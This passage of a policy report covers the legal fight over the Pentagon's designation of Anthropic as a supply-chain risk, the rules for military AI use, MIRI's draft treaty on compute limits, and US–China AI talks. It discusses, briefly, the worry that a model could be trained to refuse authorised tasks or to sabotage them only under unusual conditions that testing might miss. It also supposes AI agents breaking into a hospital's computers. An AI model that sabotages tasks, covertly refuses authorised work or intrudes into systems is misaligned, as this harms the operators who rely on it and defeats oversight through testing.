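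Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Sources give different dates for the designation because Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

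In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court considered the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September. The combined effect of the two rulings is narrower than Hegseth's original announcement:

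| Use of Claude | Under the February announcements | After both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| On Pentagon systems | Banned after a transition of up to six months | The Pentagon may ban it |
| By a contractor in its work for the Pentagon | Banned | The Pentagon may ban it |
| By the same contractor in unrelated work | Banned | Allowed |
| By a civilian agency | Banned | Allowed if the agency wants it |

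The D.C. Circuit judges split two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions.

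The technical evidence helps explain the disagreement. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a copy of Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and its usage policy was only a contract. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the two bans without Anthropic knowing. The Pentagon's more realistic worry was that Anthropic could train the next version to refuse certain tasks.

But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. Testers can usually find an open refusal by asking the model to do the task. They might miss sabotage that appears only under unusual conditions, but the government gave Lin no good evidence that Anthropic planned such sabotage. The majority's argument therefore supports declining to buy the next model more strongly than it supports treating Anthropic as a saboteur.

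The Pentagon's supporters argue that the military shouldn't depend on a company that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, makes this case. The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but it doesn't justify making a contractor stop using Claude in its work for civilian customers.

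On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover potentially every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch, though three cases are a small sample.

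The $200 million agreement was small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but Anthropic told Lin that the wider ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion. Amodei still refused to change his decision, so the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. As of September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

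OpenAI, another supplier, says its defence contracts have similar limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Lin's ruling. He was criticising a rival that had just won the work, but there could be a real difference between the two companies' limits. A contract that bans only illegal surveillance adds little to the law, while a ban on all mass surveillance of Americans would deny the Pentagon something it might want.

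Ordinary government purchasing probably influenced what Anthropic built more than Hegseth's threats did. Before the dispute, Anthropic had voluntarily developed Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, with fewer restrictions than its commercial models.

### Rules on military operators

The law of armed conflict applies mainly to the people who plan and carry out attacks. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties are the same whether the target came from a staff officer or an AI model. An engineer who trained the model a year earlier usually has no part in the decision to attack.

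In an extreme case, a supplier can be responsible for a customer's crimes. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, who owned a pest-control firm, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, of supplying poison gas to concentration camps while knowing that the SS used it to kill people. Both men were hanged. A developer's chief executive who knowingly supplied a model for a massacre could face a similar charge. But this precedent applies only if the supplier knew of the crime, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

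States also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policies. The review normally starts when a military wants to build a general-purpose model into a weapon, because the model alone is not one.

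The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. It requires that the weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need.

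Suppose the Pentagon wants a drone that uses a commercial model to choose its own targets. Officials might reject the drone because the model confuses ambulances with military trucks. The developer would lose that sale but could keep the model, sell it to hospitals and train a larger one. If the officials approved the drone, the commander would be responsible for using it lawfully.

These rules affect developers mainly through contracts and testing. The Pentagon can pay for a version that makes fewer mistakes, require the developer to share test results, or refuse to buy until the model improves. Such conditions can change what a developer trains if it wants the contract enough. They have no effect on a developer that doesn't sell to the military. A department that wants fewer limits on a model can also use its purchasing power to have them removed.

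### What a treaty would require at home

An international agreement could commit governments to restrict their own developers. It would bind the governments, which would then have to pass laws binding companies and people. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each member must make the banned activities a crime for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad.

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits:

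- Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring.
- They would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations.
- They would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility.
- They would prohibit research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

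The training limit is far stricter than any law in force. DeepSeek-V3.2 would have exceeded it by a factor of more than four. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A determined group could therefore do some unmonitored training on a small cluster, but could not complete a large run in a useful time.

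The research ban would affect individuals most directly. Without it, better algorithms would weaken the training limit each year, as they would any fixed compute threshold. But enforcing it would require a government to stop researchers from working on some ideas, including ideas they could develop without a large cluster. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would raise the same free-speech problems as the encryption controls.

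Critics can object that, under the draft, people would give up many useful models to prevent a danger that may not exist. The draft would also give officials detailed knowledge of who owns and uses advanced chips, which an authoritarian government could abuse. MIRI's researchers can answer that these harms are small compared with extinction. That answer will persuade only people who think the risk of extinction is substantial, and experts disagree widely about that risk.

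A more practical objection is that a government may cheat because it wants an advanced model for itself. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A government that signed an AI treaty could stop its commercial developers while letting a military laboratory continue. Inspectors would therefore need access to military as well as commercial data centres, which both Washington and Beijing would probably resist. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

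The Chinese government might find it easier than the US government to impose the limits. It has already kept two founders in the country without charging them, whereas the US government would need a new law from Congress and would face court challenges. But the Chinese government could also use its control to hide a favoured developer's work, which courts and journalists might make harder in the United States.

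The two governments have agreed to much less so far. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a rule for military operators. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November, but neither announced a limit on training or releasing AI models.

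An incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital's computers, a quick explanation from Beijing might stop Washington from treating the breach as a deliberate attack. Talks could also help the two governments agree on terms and technical methods before they attempt a treaty. Caroline Zier, who leads national security initiatives at OpenAI, urged negotiators to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared. OpenAI would have secrets to protect in such an exchange, but her advice is sensible for both sides.

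### The four questions for state-backed developers

The US Entity List puts duties on a Chinese developer's suppliers. An exit ban prohibits a named person from leaving the country. A treaty would bind an executive only after their own government passed a law to enforce it. Rules for military operators usually don't bind the developer directly.

A founder who can't leave China can still train a model there, and a sanctioned developer can use Chinese chips and investors. An American executive can turn down a contract to build a military model, but the Pentagon can then buy from a competitor. If a law restricted only commercial training, a developer might be able to continue the same work for the military.

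A government that commissions a model can learn about the training run before it starts. Other authorities may learn less than usual because the work may be classified. Under a treaty, the other members would need to detect a run that the host government was helping to hide.

The consequences for individuals depend heavily on where they live. Xiao and Ji lost their freedom to travel although they were not charged, while Amodei defied the Pentagon and kept his job. A government that wants a model built can also protect the person who approves it by declining to prosecute or extradite them. Chinese law generally forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, so a Chinese founder in Hangzhou who was indicted in the United States would risk arrest only on trips abroad.
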